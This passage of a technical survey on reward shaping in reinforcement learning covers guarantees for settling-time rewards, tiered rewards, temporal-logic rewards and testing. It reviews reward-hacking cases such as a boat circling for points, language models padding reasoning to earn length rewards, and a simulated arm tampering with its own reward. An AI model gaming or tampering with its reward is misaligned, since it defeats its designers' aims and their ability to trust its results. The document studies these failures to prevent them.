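Suppose the base reward is 0 everywhere, γ = 0.99, S = 10 and N = 20. With σ = 100, the bonus must be more than 1 and at most 1.105. A bonus of 1.1 requires an exit penalty of at least 11.004, so the designer might choose 11.1.

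| Trajectory | Return | Meets the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Never enters | 0 | No |
| Enters on step 11 and stays | 99.5 | No |
| Enters on step 10 and stays | 100.5 | Yes |
| Inside from step 1, leaves on step 20, returns on step 21 | 99.92 | No |
| Inside from step 1, leaves on step 21, returns on step 22 | 100.02 | Yes |
| Enters on step 10, leaves on step 21, returns on step 22 | 90.5 | Yes |

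A return above 100 guarantees that the trajectory meets the specification, but the last row shows that a trajectory with a lower return can also meet it.

The procedure does not need a model of the dynamics:

1. Work out U_out, U_in and L_in from the formula for the base reward.
2. Choose σ above U_out/(1 − γ) + (U_in − L_in) × γ^S/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ^S)], which ensures that a suitable bonus exists.
3. Choose b above σ(1 − γ) − L_in, but no larger than the third condition allows.
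4. Choose p at least as large as the fourth condition requires.
5. Train on the base reward plus the two new terms.

These steps always produce a reward, but the system may be physically unable to meet the specification. For example, if it starts 10 units from the region and moves at most 0.1 units per step, no controller can get it there in fewer than 100 steps.

After training, the designer can compare the highest Q-value in the starting state with σ. If it exceeds σ by more than the estimation error, the controller meets the specification. The designer cannot tell the size of this error from the Q-values, so running the controller without random actions is a safer test. De Lellis and colleagues suggest doing this at intervals during training and stopping once the return exceeds σ. If the run lasts at least N steps, the designer can also check directly whether the system arrived in time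 and stayed.

### The pendulum and the lunar lander

In the first experiment, a simulated motor had to swing a pendulum up from hanging and balance it. The goal region contained all states within a distance of 0.42 from upright and motionless, calculated from the angle in radians and the speed in radians per second. The settling time was 500 steps, N was 1,000 and γ was 0.99. The base reward was the negative sum of the squared angle, a tenth of the squared speed and a small torque term, so it ranged from about −16.3 to 0.

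De Lellis and colleagues set σ to 10,000 and chose the largest bonus the conditions allow, about 15,200 per step. The exit penalty was then about 35 billion, while the discounted value of staying inside forever is about 1.52 million. Like the failure penalties in the third section, the exit penalty has to be large enough to make up for discounting, which reduces a penalty on step 1,000 to 0.0044% of its original size.

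Q-learning produced a controller that swung the pendulum up and stabilised it in time in each of five independent training sessions. The amount of training is unclear, because the paper's text gives 1,000 episodes per session while its plot of the pendulum's returns runs to 10,000.

The numbers did not have to be this large. The table applies the same inequalities to other thresholds and to a higher discount factor. De Lellis and colleagues tested only the first row. The last column gives the latest step on which the pendulum can enter and still be guaranteed a return above σ, provided it then stays for good.

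| γ | σ | Largest bonus | Smallest exit penalty | Latest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 15,200 | 35 billion | about 485 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 1,520 | 3.5 billion | about 405 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 155 | 350 million | about 230 |
| 0.999 | 100,000 | 165 | 176,000 | about 440 |

Lowering the threshold reduces the bonus and penalty required, but it also means that more of the trajectories that arrive in time are missed. Raising the discount factor reduces them far more, because a penalty on step 1,000 keeps 37% of its weight at γ = 0.999. De Lellis and colleagues advise making the bonus and penalty as small as the conditions allow, because large, infrequent rewards can make learning harder.

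The pendulum's training returns fell as its controller improved. During training the agent took a random action 5% of the time, and near the upright position a random push can tip the pendulum out of the region, which incurs the exit penalty. As the agent learned to reach the region sooner, it incurred this penalty more often and earlier, when discounting reduces it less. An exit on step 100 lowers the return by about 13 billion, compared with about 0.23 billion for an exit on step 500.

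Q-learning could still find a good policy because its updates use the value of the best next action, even if the agent then takes a random one. But a designer who looked only at the training returns would have thought the agent was getting worse. De Lellis and colleagues suggest reducing the share of random actions late in training, though the right rate depends on the problem.

The second experiment used Double DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, on Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. The base reward gives 100 once for coming to rest, but the bound U_out is computed as if the lander could receive 100 at every step outside the pad, so σ has to be above 10,000. With σ = 12,000, the bonus was about 3,040 and the exit penalty about 6.9 billion. All five sessions produced controllers that met the specification.

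However, the training simulation stopped once the spacecraft landed, so the agent never left the region or incurred the exit penalty. The experiment therefore does not show that a neural network can learn from a penalty of this size, and the fourth section gives reasons to doubt that it can.

### When chance can push the system out

The guarantee assumes deterministic dynamics, and De Lellis and colleagues leave random disturbances to future work. A simple calculation with their pendulum numbers, which is not a finding of their paper, shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that a disturbance pushes the pendulum out of the region with probability q at each step, whatever the controller does. The expected added reward for a step that starts inside is

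15,200 × (1 − q) − 35,000,000,000 × q.

This is negative if q is above about 4.3 in 10 million, or one push in 2.3 million steps. For larger q, the best policy is never to enter the region. The base reward is too small to affect the result much. A controller already inside should still stay, because leaving would incur the whole penalty at once.

Random exploration creates the same problem for a learner such as SARSA, which takes its own random actions into account. If 5% of its actions are random and one random action in 100,000 pushes the pendulum out, the chance of this happening is 5 in 10 million per step. At that rate, the learner would estimate a higher return from staying away from the upright position.

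Changing σ barely affects the tolerated chance, because the largest bonus and the smallest penalty shrink together. When the base reward is small, the limit is roughly

(1 − γ) × γ^(N−1)/(1 − γ^S).

At γ = 0.999 the limit is about 0.09% per step, some 2,000 times higher than at γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, the limit approaches 1/S, which is 0.2% per step for the pendulum.

When outcomes are random, a policy can also violate the specification even though its expected return is above the threshold. In the earlier example with σ = 100, suppose that a risky action reaches the region on the first step in 95% of attempts and never reaches it in the other 5%. Its expected return is 0.95 × 110 = 104.5, which is above the threshold. A safe route that always arrives on step 8 meets the specification every time but returns only 102.5. The optimal policy therefore takes the risky action and violates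 the specification in one run out of 20.

A specification for a random system therefore has to state how much failure it allows. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* defines a goal-reaching property with such an allowance, ε. A designer could enforce this limit with the constrained methods from the third section, which keep the risk separate from the reward.

*Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025) bases the reward on a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance under which neighbouring trajectories move closer together. It proves that an optimal policy for this reward makes the system converge to its reference trajectory, and gives conditions under which the policy tolerates errors in a learned model of the dynamics. But the proof does not limit how long convergence takes, so it does not guarantee a settling time.

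### Ranking regions from bad to good

A designer can also rank regions of the state space and give more reward in the better ones. *Technical Report on Reinforcement Learning Control on the Lucas-Nülle Inverted Pendulum* uses three reward levels for its controller of a real pendulum on a cart. The report multiplies every reward by 1 − γ, so the last column gives the value of staying in a region forever.

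| Region | What the reward encourages | Value of staying forever |
|---|---|---|
| C: the speed command is beyond the cart's limit | Commands closer to the limit | Below −1 |
| B: the command is feasible and the pendulum is more than 45° from upright | A smaller angle | −1 to −0.5 |
| A: the command is feasible and the pendulum is within 45° of upright | Slow rotation and a centred cart | −0.5 to 1 |

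The ranges don't overlap, so a step in a lower region never earns more reward than a step in a higher one. Region A has its own formula because an agent that had learned to swing the pendulum up tended to keep it spinning and collect a high reward each time the pendulum passed the top. According to the report, the angle reward alone describes the balancing task completely in theory. The extra level makes the task easier to learn.

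Ten controllers each trained on the real machine for 30 minutes. All ten learned to swing the pendulum up, and nine could keep it balanced indefinitely. The average rewards suggest that some did not keep the cart centred. At least one relied on a safety program to help swing the pendulum up. The program drives the cart back to the middle at full speed when it nears the end of the track, and no region carried a penalty for triggering it.

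*Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) finds that a reward for slow movement is often unnecessary. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to raise the expected return, solved various stabilisation problems with rewards based only on position. The controller still had to observe the speed, since performance was much worse without it. The reward also had to include every position variable that mattered to the goal. A designer could therefore try region A without its rotation term first, and add the term only if the agent keeps spinning.

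#### Tiered Reward

The ranges in the pendulum report carry no proof about the resulting policy. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, prove such a result for tasks with goals and obstacles that both end the episode. All other states form the background. The rule is

obstacle reward < background reward/(1 − γ) < goal reward.

The middle term is the value of staying in the background forever. Reaching the goal must be better than this, and hitting an obstacle must be worse.

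Under this rule, the optimal policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle by every time step, with a strict difference in at least one of these probabilities. Compared with staying in the background forever, reaching the goal raises the return and hitting an obstacle lowers it, with both changes discounted by the time of arrival. A policy that was better in this sense would therefore have a higher return than the optimal policy, which is impossible. The proof also covers random dynamics.

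Ranking the three rewards in the right order is not enough. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 correctly ordered sets of rewards at random for a small grid with lava and a goal, and 90.5% led to policies that another policy beat at both reaching the goal and avoiding the lava. One bad set gave −1 for lava, −0.9 for each background step and 0 for the goal. At γ = 0.9, staying in the background forever gives a return of −9, so falling into the lava for −1 is the better option under these rewards.

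With a reward of −1 per step in the corridor and γ = 0.99, the tier rule requires a reward below −100 for the pit. In the fourth section, anything below −6.80 was enough when the goal gave 1, but calculating that threshold required knowing the distances. The tier rule is stricter because it works for any map.

The rule doesn't determine how to trade off risk against success. Suppose one policy reaches the goal in 90% of runs and hits an obstacle in 10%, while another reaches the goal in 70% and never hits an obstacle. If the goal gives 1, the background 0 and an obstacle −1, the first policy scores 0.8 and the second 0.7, ignoring discounting. If an obstacle gives −5 instead, the first scores 0.4 and the second still scores 0.7. Both reward functions satisfy the rule, so a designer who has to limit risk still needs to tune the penalty.

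For tasks with subgoals, Zhou and colleagues extend the rule to more tiers. All rewards are zero or negative, and each tier's reward must be lower than the reward of the next tier up divided by 1 − γ, so the penalties grow quickly toward the lowest tier. With six tiers, a reward of 0 at the goal and −0.1 in the tier below it, the lowest tier's reward must be about −1,100 at γ = 0.9 and about −10 million at γ = 0.99.

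They tested six tiers on the four-flag grid from the previous section, with 30 training runs for each reward. Q-learning was fastest with the tiered reward. When the estimates started at zero, it did far worse with the same tier values used as a potential than with a plain penalty of 1 per step. With a negative potential, staying in the same tier gives a positive shaping reward, so the learner tends to repeat moves that make no progress. High starting estimates made the comparison fairer, and the tiered reward still did better.

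Three tiers also gave the fastest learning on three simulated navigation tasks with a neural network and image inputs. To keep training stable, Zhou and colleagues rescaled the rewards to lie between −1 and 0, which compressed the upper tiers' rewards to within 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁵ of 0. In a task with four rooms, five tiers worked best. Adding more slowed learning, which they attribute to this compression. In these tests, they also lowered the discount factor to 0.5 to keep the rewards small before rescaling.

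Tiered Reward suits tasks that end at the goal. It sets no deadline and assumes the agent cannot leave a goal state, so it does not guarantee that a controller will hold a pendulum upright.

### Rewards from formal specifications

Requirements often involve order and timing, which a fixed ranking of states cannot express. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. Its formulas combine conditions on measured quantities with "always", "eventually" and "until", each of which can have a time window. The pendulum's specification would be that it must enter the region within 500 steps and then remain inside until step 1,000.

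The logic also gives each trajectory a number, its robustness, which is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it doesn't. In the most common version, "always" takes the smallest margin over time and "eventually" takes the largest. For example, if the limit is 2° from upright and a pole's angles are 1°, 1.5° and 3°, the margins are 1, 0.5 and −1. The robustness of "always within 2°" is then −1, and that of "eventually within 2°" is 1.

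A single number for the whole trajectory does not indicate which actions were good. *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* (Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2019) therefore computes the robustness over short windows and gives each state its own reward after a delay. The paper tests this on a cart that balances a pole. The usual reward for this task is 1 for every step within wide limits, and controllers trained on it often let the cart drift slowly, because the episode ends before the cart reaches the edge.

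The formula requires the pole to stay within 2°, the cart to stay within 0.5 units of the centre, and the cart's speed to keep returning to nearly zero. With 15-step windows, the agent learned to balance for longer much earlier in training than an agent with the usual reward. The comparison reports episode length and reward, so it does not show how much the drift decreased.

Adding up margins can also change the meaning of the requirement. A controller with a margin of 2 on nine steps and −1 on the tenth has a total of 17, while one with a margin of 0.5 on all ten steps has a total of only 5, even though only the second satisfies "always". A designer who uses robustness as a reward at every step therefore has to penalize violations enough to outweigh large margins at other steps.

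For requirements about order, a program can translate the formula into an automaton that records which parts of the task the agent has completed. Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023), in *Certified reinforcement learning with logic guidance*, do this for linear temporal logic, which describes the order of events, in systems with unknown dynamics and continuous states. Reward machines use the same idea to give different rewards at different stages. The automaton serves the same purpose as the flags that one-time bonuses need (see the first section). Two papers from 2026, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* and *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, combine reward machines with signal temporal logic. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) instead bases its reward on tubes through space and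 time.

#### Rewards from a verified model

A designer can also derive the safety part of a reward from a hybrid-system model, which combines a controller's discrete decisions with continuous motion. *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Qian and Mitsch, 2023) starts from a train-protection model that a theorem prover had shown to be safe, and derives a formula that checks whether an action stays within the model's limits and by what margin. The agent receives its usual reward for safe actions. An unsafe action has a negative margin, which is added to the usual reward as a penalty. Safe actions get no bonus for a larger margin, because such a bonus could make the agent too cautious.

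The margins have different units, such as metres and metres per second, so some need rescaling. One option is to cube the violations, which enlarges 2 to 8 but shrinks 0.5 to 0.125. For speed violations below 1, Qian and Mitsch therefore use the cube root, which turns 0.5 into about 0.79.

The rewards were tested on a simulated car that had to drive close to a changing speed limit. Training with the unscaled safety reward converged after about 1,250 epochs, compared with 3,000 for a hand-written reward, although the two used different learning rates. Some of the resulting controllers still broke the limit when a lower one was coming up. In a second setup, the formula was designed to favour reaching each limit only at the end of its stretch of road. With extra weight on speed, the car reached 80 km/h just before a 40 km/h zone and entered that zone too fast.

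The theorem prover's guarantee applies only if the controller obeys the formula, and a reward encourages this but does not ensure it. Qian and Mitsch suggest adding a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions.

They also tried the safety margin as a potential, and those controllers did not violate the formula. However, their shaping term left out the discount factor, and this omission can change the optimal policy (see the fifth section). *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* ranks safety above both reaching the target and comfort, and also uses potentials to preserve the optimal policies. Because such a method does not change which policies are optimal, the base reward must already make the safe policy the best one.

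## Cases in which shaped rewards produced unwanted behaviour

A designer who adds reward to change the best policy may change it in an unwanted way. Reward hacking means obtaining high reward in a way that serves the designer's aim badly. Fixing it requires rewriting the reward, whereas an agent that performs badly because it has not finished learning needs more training.

The corridor example shows how to tell the two apart. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, each arrival in cell 5 gives a bonus of 0.1, the agent starts in cell 5, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

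| Behaviour | Base return | Return with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Moves at random | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| Stays in cell 5 forever | 0 | 10 |

The agent that moves at random earns less reward than the intended behaviour would, even with the bonus, so it could earn more by learning further. The agent that stays in cell 5 earns ten times as much as the intended behaviour, so further training will only reinforce staying there. Some cases involve both a misleading reward and poor learning. The bicycle in the second section could earn reward by circling, but its learner may also have settled on a poor policy.

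*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy. The proxy reward is the one used in training, and the true reward captures what the designer wants. The two must be correlated while the agent follows the reference policy, which rules out proxies that never resembled the designer's aim. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy in the corridor moves at random, staying in cell 5 counts as reward hacking, because it earns a true reward of 0 and random movement earns 0.36.

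### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter test that needs no reference policy. Under this test, a proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, a change of policy that raises the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, the two rewards are unhackable. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two, but the owner would rather have the other two cleaned. Rounding can cause the same problem. A proxy of 1 for every room is unhackable when the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. If the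 last room is worth 3, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two, but the proxy ranks it lower.

In the cleaning example, the robot either cleans a room or does not. Most learners can also choose actions at random, which makes the condition for an unhackable proxy much stricter. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same return.

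The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose that the same policy is best under both rewards and the same policy is worst. If the agent follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise, both returns rise linearly from their lowest value to their highest as λ goes from 0 to 1. Now suppose that another policy's proxy return is 60% of the way up its range and its true return is 40% of the way up. The mixture with λ = 0.5 has a higher true return than this policy but a lower proxy return, so the rewards are hackable. They are unhackable only if every policy is equally far up both ranges, which means that the two rewards rank all policies identically. The proof for policies that cannot remember a coin toss is harder but has the same conclusion.

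Potential-based shaping passes this test, because it lowers every policy's return from a given start by the same amount. Ordinary bonus regions generally fail it, even when they are too small to change the optimal policy. The bonus of 0.005 for each arrival in cell 5, from the sixth section, is an example. Compare two agents that start in cell 5 and dawdle on the way to the goal:

| Policy | Base return | Return with the bonus |
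|---|---|---|
| In cell 5, stays with probability 50% at each step | 0.951 | 0.956 |
| In cell 6, stays with probability 40% at each step | 0.954 | 0.954 |

The bonus reverses the order of the two policies, so the rewards are hackable. Both policies are within about 1% of the best return, which illustrates the paper's result that considering only near-optimal policies does not prevent hackability. But the policy favoured by the bonus has a base return only 0.003 lower than the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

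Useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies. If the agent always starts in cell 5 and each policy assigns one fixed action to each cell, any bonus below the second section's threshold of 0.0096 is unhackable. Every policy that reaches the goal returns 0.961, and no policy that misses it returns as much. A learner that explores at random also uses policies outside this set, so the guarantee does not cover its training.

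### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of reward hacking in the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward because it assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players. It had found a loop that earned reward on every lap, like those in the second section.

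Accounts differ on whether this was a shaping error. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward and attributes the circling to shaping that is not potential-based. In OpenAI's account, the game's own score came from hitting the targets, so nobody had added them to a reward for finishing.

The remedy depends on whether the base reward is finishing or the score. If it is finishing, a designer can turn the target bonuses into differences of a potential, so that the agent gains nothing by circling. If it is the score, potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies, including any that circle, so the designer has to write a new base reward.

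### The flipped block

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to put one Lego brick on top of another. With a reward only for finished stacks, the arm never learned the full task. They therefore added rewards for earlier stages, giving 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 cm above the table and 1 for stacking it. Further rewards rose smoothly as the arm approached the first brick and then as it carried that brick towards the second.

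During the design of these rewards, one version measured the brick's height from the wrong point, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the bottom face. An arm that turned the brick upside down raised that face without lifting the brick, and collected the reward for a grasp. They suggest that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

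Popov and colleagues mention two more failures. Some agents learned a grip unsuitable for stacking. Others held the brick without stacking it, because the reward for grasping would stop before the reward for stacking began.

With the published reward values, holding the brick forever is not the best policy. If placing it takes ten steps without reward, the arm gives up 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. It then earns 0.75 more per step than it did by holding the brick, so it recovers the loss in four steps of a 150-step episode. Either the failure occurred with different values, or the agent had not yet experienced a finished stack, in which case this was slow learning rather than reward hacking.

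With the final reward, the trained controller stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. The team also trained controllers using only a reward for finished stacks, by starting episodes at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task. All of these runs succeeded within a million steps. This method avoids the risks of shaping, but the designer first needs a working controller or a human demonstrator.

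### Larger networks and sudden changes

A faulty reward can appear sound because the agent is not capable enough to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by writing nine faulty rewards for four simulations. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each one and scored the networks on a true reward they had also defined.

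| Simulation | Fault in the training reward | True reward fell with network size? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic policy | Too small a cost for illness | No | No |
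| Epidemic policy | No cost for political unpopularity | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Smooth movement counts too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Extra penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces financial cost | Yes | No |

In the clearest case, an agent controlled some of the cars on a motorway with a slip road and received reward for the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road so that the other cars could drive freely.

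Suppose ten cars are on the motorway and one is on the slip road. If the car on the slip road merges, all eleven travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other ten travel at 25, and the average speed rises to 250/11 ≈ 22.7 metres per second. A reward based on average speed is therefore higher when the car stops, although its passengers never arrive and the average commute gets much longer.

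A car either merges or waits, so there is no intermediate behaviour between these two policies. The best policy in the corridor also switches abruptly as the bonus in cell 5 grows. A designer who plots true reward against network size may therefore see a steady line until the drop.

Factors other than size also mattered. When the cars could control their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. When more testing for infections gave the epidemic agent better information, the proxy reward again stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly.

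In most cases the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, even for the trained agents. Only the reward for average speed on the motorway was negatively correlated with the true reward. A designer who checks that two rewards usually rise together can still miss a policy that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

Whether some of these results are failures depends on what counts as the true reward. The larger insulin controllers reduced the patient's health risk, but Pan and colleagues count the result as a failure because the extra insulin cost more than the avoided hospital visits. Many patients would accept that trade. Pan and colleagues also designed the rewards to be faulty, so five failures in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail.

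Some agents exploited the simulator instead of the reward formula. In Riverraid, agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it survived without shooting. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, distinguishes flawed rewards that the designer has to rewrite from gaps in the simulated environment that need closing. It describes the boundary as fuzzy because the reward and the environment define the task together.

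### Rewards designed by trial and error

Most designers adjust a reward until the agent does what they want. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. To see what this process produces, the researchers gave 30 experts a small grid world and asked them to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings.

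The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent counts as fed for a time step only if it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to be fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The reward function assigns one value to each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

In a study by Booth and colleagues, 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose optimal policy did not match the task. The researchers attribute this partly to how experts think about reward. Experts tend to judge how good each situation is compared with the others, whereas the agent maximises the sum of rewards over time.

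A designer might sensibly rank an agent's states by giving a reward of 1 for being fed, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being hungry and thirsty. But if food and water are six moves apart, an agent that keeps eating averages only about 0.13 per step, because it spends much of its time walking back to the water while hungry and thirsty. An agent that stays at the water and drinks averages at least 0.35 and never eats. The reward of 0.5 for a subgoal has created a bonus region around the water.

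Booth and colleagues also found that 68% of the experts had overfitted their reward to their chosen algorithm or settings, so it did worse with others. A larger experiment with 5,196 reward functions supports this. For Q-learning agents, some rewards that scored well at one discount factor or learning rate scored badly at another. Across the experiments, a reward's rank under one setup was a poor predictor of its rank under another.

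An overfitted reward can make a comparison between algorithms misleading. If a team tunes the reward for one algorithm and then removes a component of that algorithm, the score may fall because the reward no longer suits the algorithm, even if the component was useless.

These percentages come from a toy task and measure different things. An agent trained on a reward with the wrong optimal policy may still behave well if training stops before it finds that policy. The 53% therefore shows how often experts misjudge which policy a reward makes optimal, not how often their agents fail.

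### Rewards written by a language model

Wang and colleagues, whose success rates appear in the first section, examined why reward functions written by language models fail. One of the most damaging faults was what they call reward flooding, where small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One function for the 8×8 key-and-door task gave 0.02 for each step forward. The agent walked in circles, collected a high total and completed the task in about 5% of episodes. With their discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.02 at every step forever is worth 2, more than a single success reward of 1.

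Another common fault was that reward functions contained errors about the simulator, such as a bonus attached to the wrong action number. These errors largely disappeared when the prompt described every action and data field. A few functions had bonuses too small to guide the agent.

To fix such faults, the training program tested each function for 500 episodes. If the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of episodes succeeded, the program warned the language model of reward hacking. If the average was below 0.1 and fewer than 10% of episodes succeeded, it warned that the shaping might be too weak. The model then rewrote the function, up to three times.

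The table shows how success depended on the input to the language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. KeyCorridor is another task from the same family of grid worlds.

| Information for the language model | Key and door, 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only, one attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Success rate and average reward after each trial | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same figures and a general list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
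| The figures, the list and the automatic warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The list of faults seems to matter most. Ten runs per condition were too few to establish that the automatic warnings added anything to it. Wang and colleagues then included the same list and full documentation in the prompt for the single attempt, and compared it with refinement for three language models on both tasks. None of the six differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The whole procedure does produce the gain in the table, but much of that gain may come from a better first prompt.

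The program's warnings about reward hacking were also unreliable. In a small test with three runs, switching them off raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. Walking tasks have no success signal, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and warned of reward hacking every time. The language model responded by removing useful terms from the reward. On Hopper, agents trained this way scored 525, while agents trained with the standard reward for the same number of episodes scored 882.

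One experiment examined whether failures came from the reward or the learner by training agents on every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds. The choice of reward function explained 96% of the variation in success on the key-and-door task, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 100%, but only about 7% on Hopper, with a range of 0% to 63%. A failed run on the key-and-door task was therefore probably due to the reward, while a better reward would have made less difference on Hopper.

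### Recent cases in robots and language models

Rewards for walking robots usually contain many terms that could produce unwanted behaviour. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026), which concerns the training of humanoid robots, describes practical locomotion rewards as weighted sums of heuristic terms. The carrying robot in the second section, which rushed to collect a per-step bonus, is an accidental failure from the same year.

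*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated reaching task with a deliberately added region where the arm can tamper with its own reward, as if holding down a button. Random movements rarely reveal the benefit, but TD3, a standard learner, consistently discovered it once the target happened to fall inside the region during an episode. A bonus region can therefore go unnoticed through much of training until the legitimate task leads the agent there.

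The same paper imitates a faulty sensor on a simulated running robot. When the robot moves fast enough and its contact force exceeds 400, it receives a bonus of ten times that force, or more than 4,000 per step. Agents trained with this bonus earned less of the original reward than agents trained without the bonus. These experiments cannot show how often real robots have such faults.

Similar failures occur when reinforcement learning trains language models to reason. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a length-based reward led a model to pad its reasoning on hard questions with repetition. A penalty for repeated phrases shortened the reasoning and improved the results. *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025) gave a small model a bonus for whole-number answers, and the model began to produce little except digits and gave fewer correct answers. *An Empirical Study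 on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) rewarded keywords that signal complex reasoning but counted at most 20 per answer, so that the model would not simply learn to produce them. Rewards for brevity can instead make answers too short. According to *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the developers of Light-R1 limited their brevity reward to keep answers from collapsing in length early in training. Length can also collapse without such a reward. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a reward for the correct label alone cut explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50.

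### How typical are these cases?

Many engineers would argue that shaped rewards usually work once tuned, and that failures get published because they are striking. The sources partly support this view. OpenAI says of imperfect proxies that "often this works well", and Skalse and colleagues write that reward hacking has usually been avoidable in practice. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of failures by 2020, but their list can't show how often shaped rewards fail, because nobody counted the ones that worked.

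The block-stacking arm also supports the objection. Its failures appeared during design, and the team corrected them. The final controller was reliable, with a success rate of 95.5%, but this result is much less well known than the flipped brick.

Wang and colleagues provide a fairer sample, because they tested rewards that people had written and tuned on 13 standard tasks. Compared with the base reward, these rewards improved average performance on ten tasks, reduced it on two and made no difference on one, where nothing worked. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The largest gain was on the key-and-door task, where success rose from 2.3% to 100%, and the largest loss was on a four-room navigation task, where it fell from 27.2% to 17.7%. On this evidence, tuned shaping helps more often than it hurts, and failure usually means a mediocre score rather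 than conspicuous misbehaviour.

However, selection can also hide failures. A team that quickly fixes a bad reward rarely writes about it, and a reward that makes an agent slightly worse may go unnoticed. Booth and colleagues did not select participants for failure, yet about half of the participants wrote a reward with the wrong optimal policy.

Successful tuning shows only that a reward works with the learner and training time used to tune it. In one of Pan and colleagues' Riverraid experiments, where the proxy reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, the proxy and true rewards at first rose together. With more training on the same reward function, the true reward fell. A designer who stopped at the early peak would have had good reason to think the reward was sound.

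## How to test a shaped reward

A designer can find many faults in a shaped reward before training. Other faults show up only when a learner reaches states that the designer did not think of, so the designer also needs to test the reward during and after training.

### Ranking a few trajectories by hand

The easiest check is to write down a few trajectories, rank them from best to worst, and calculate their returns. The list should include a success, a crash, an agent that does nothing, and an agent that moves in a loop.

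The table shows this check applied to a faulty reward from the sixth section, the bonus of 0.1 for every move to the right in the corridor. All three trajectories start in cell 4, and γ = 0.99.

| Trajectory | Designer's rank | Return | Rank by return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks right to the goal | 1 | 1.54 | 2 |
| Steps right and left forever | 2 | 5.03 | 1 |
| Walks left into the pit | 3 | 0 | 3 |

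The loop has a higher return than success, so the designer should reject this reward. But the result of the check depends on which trajectories the designer lists and how many steps of each they add up. If the designer had listed staying in cell 4 instead of the loop, success would have had the highest return, and the only warning would have been that staying and falling into the pit both return 0. The loop overtakes the direct walk only on its 37th step, so a designer who added up only the first 20 steps would miss the problem.

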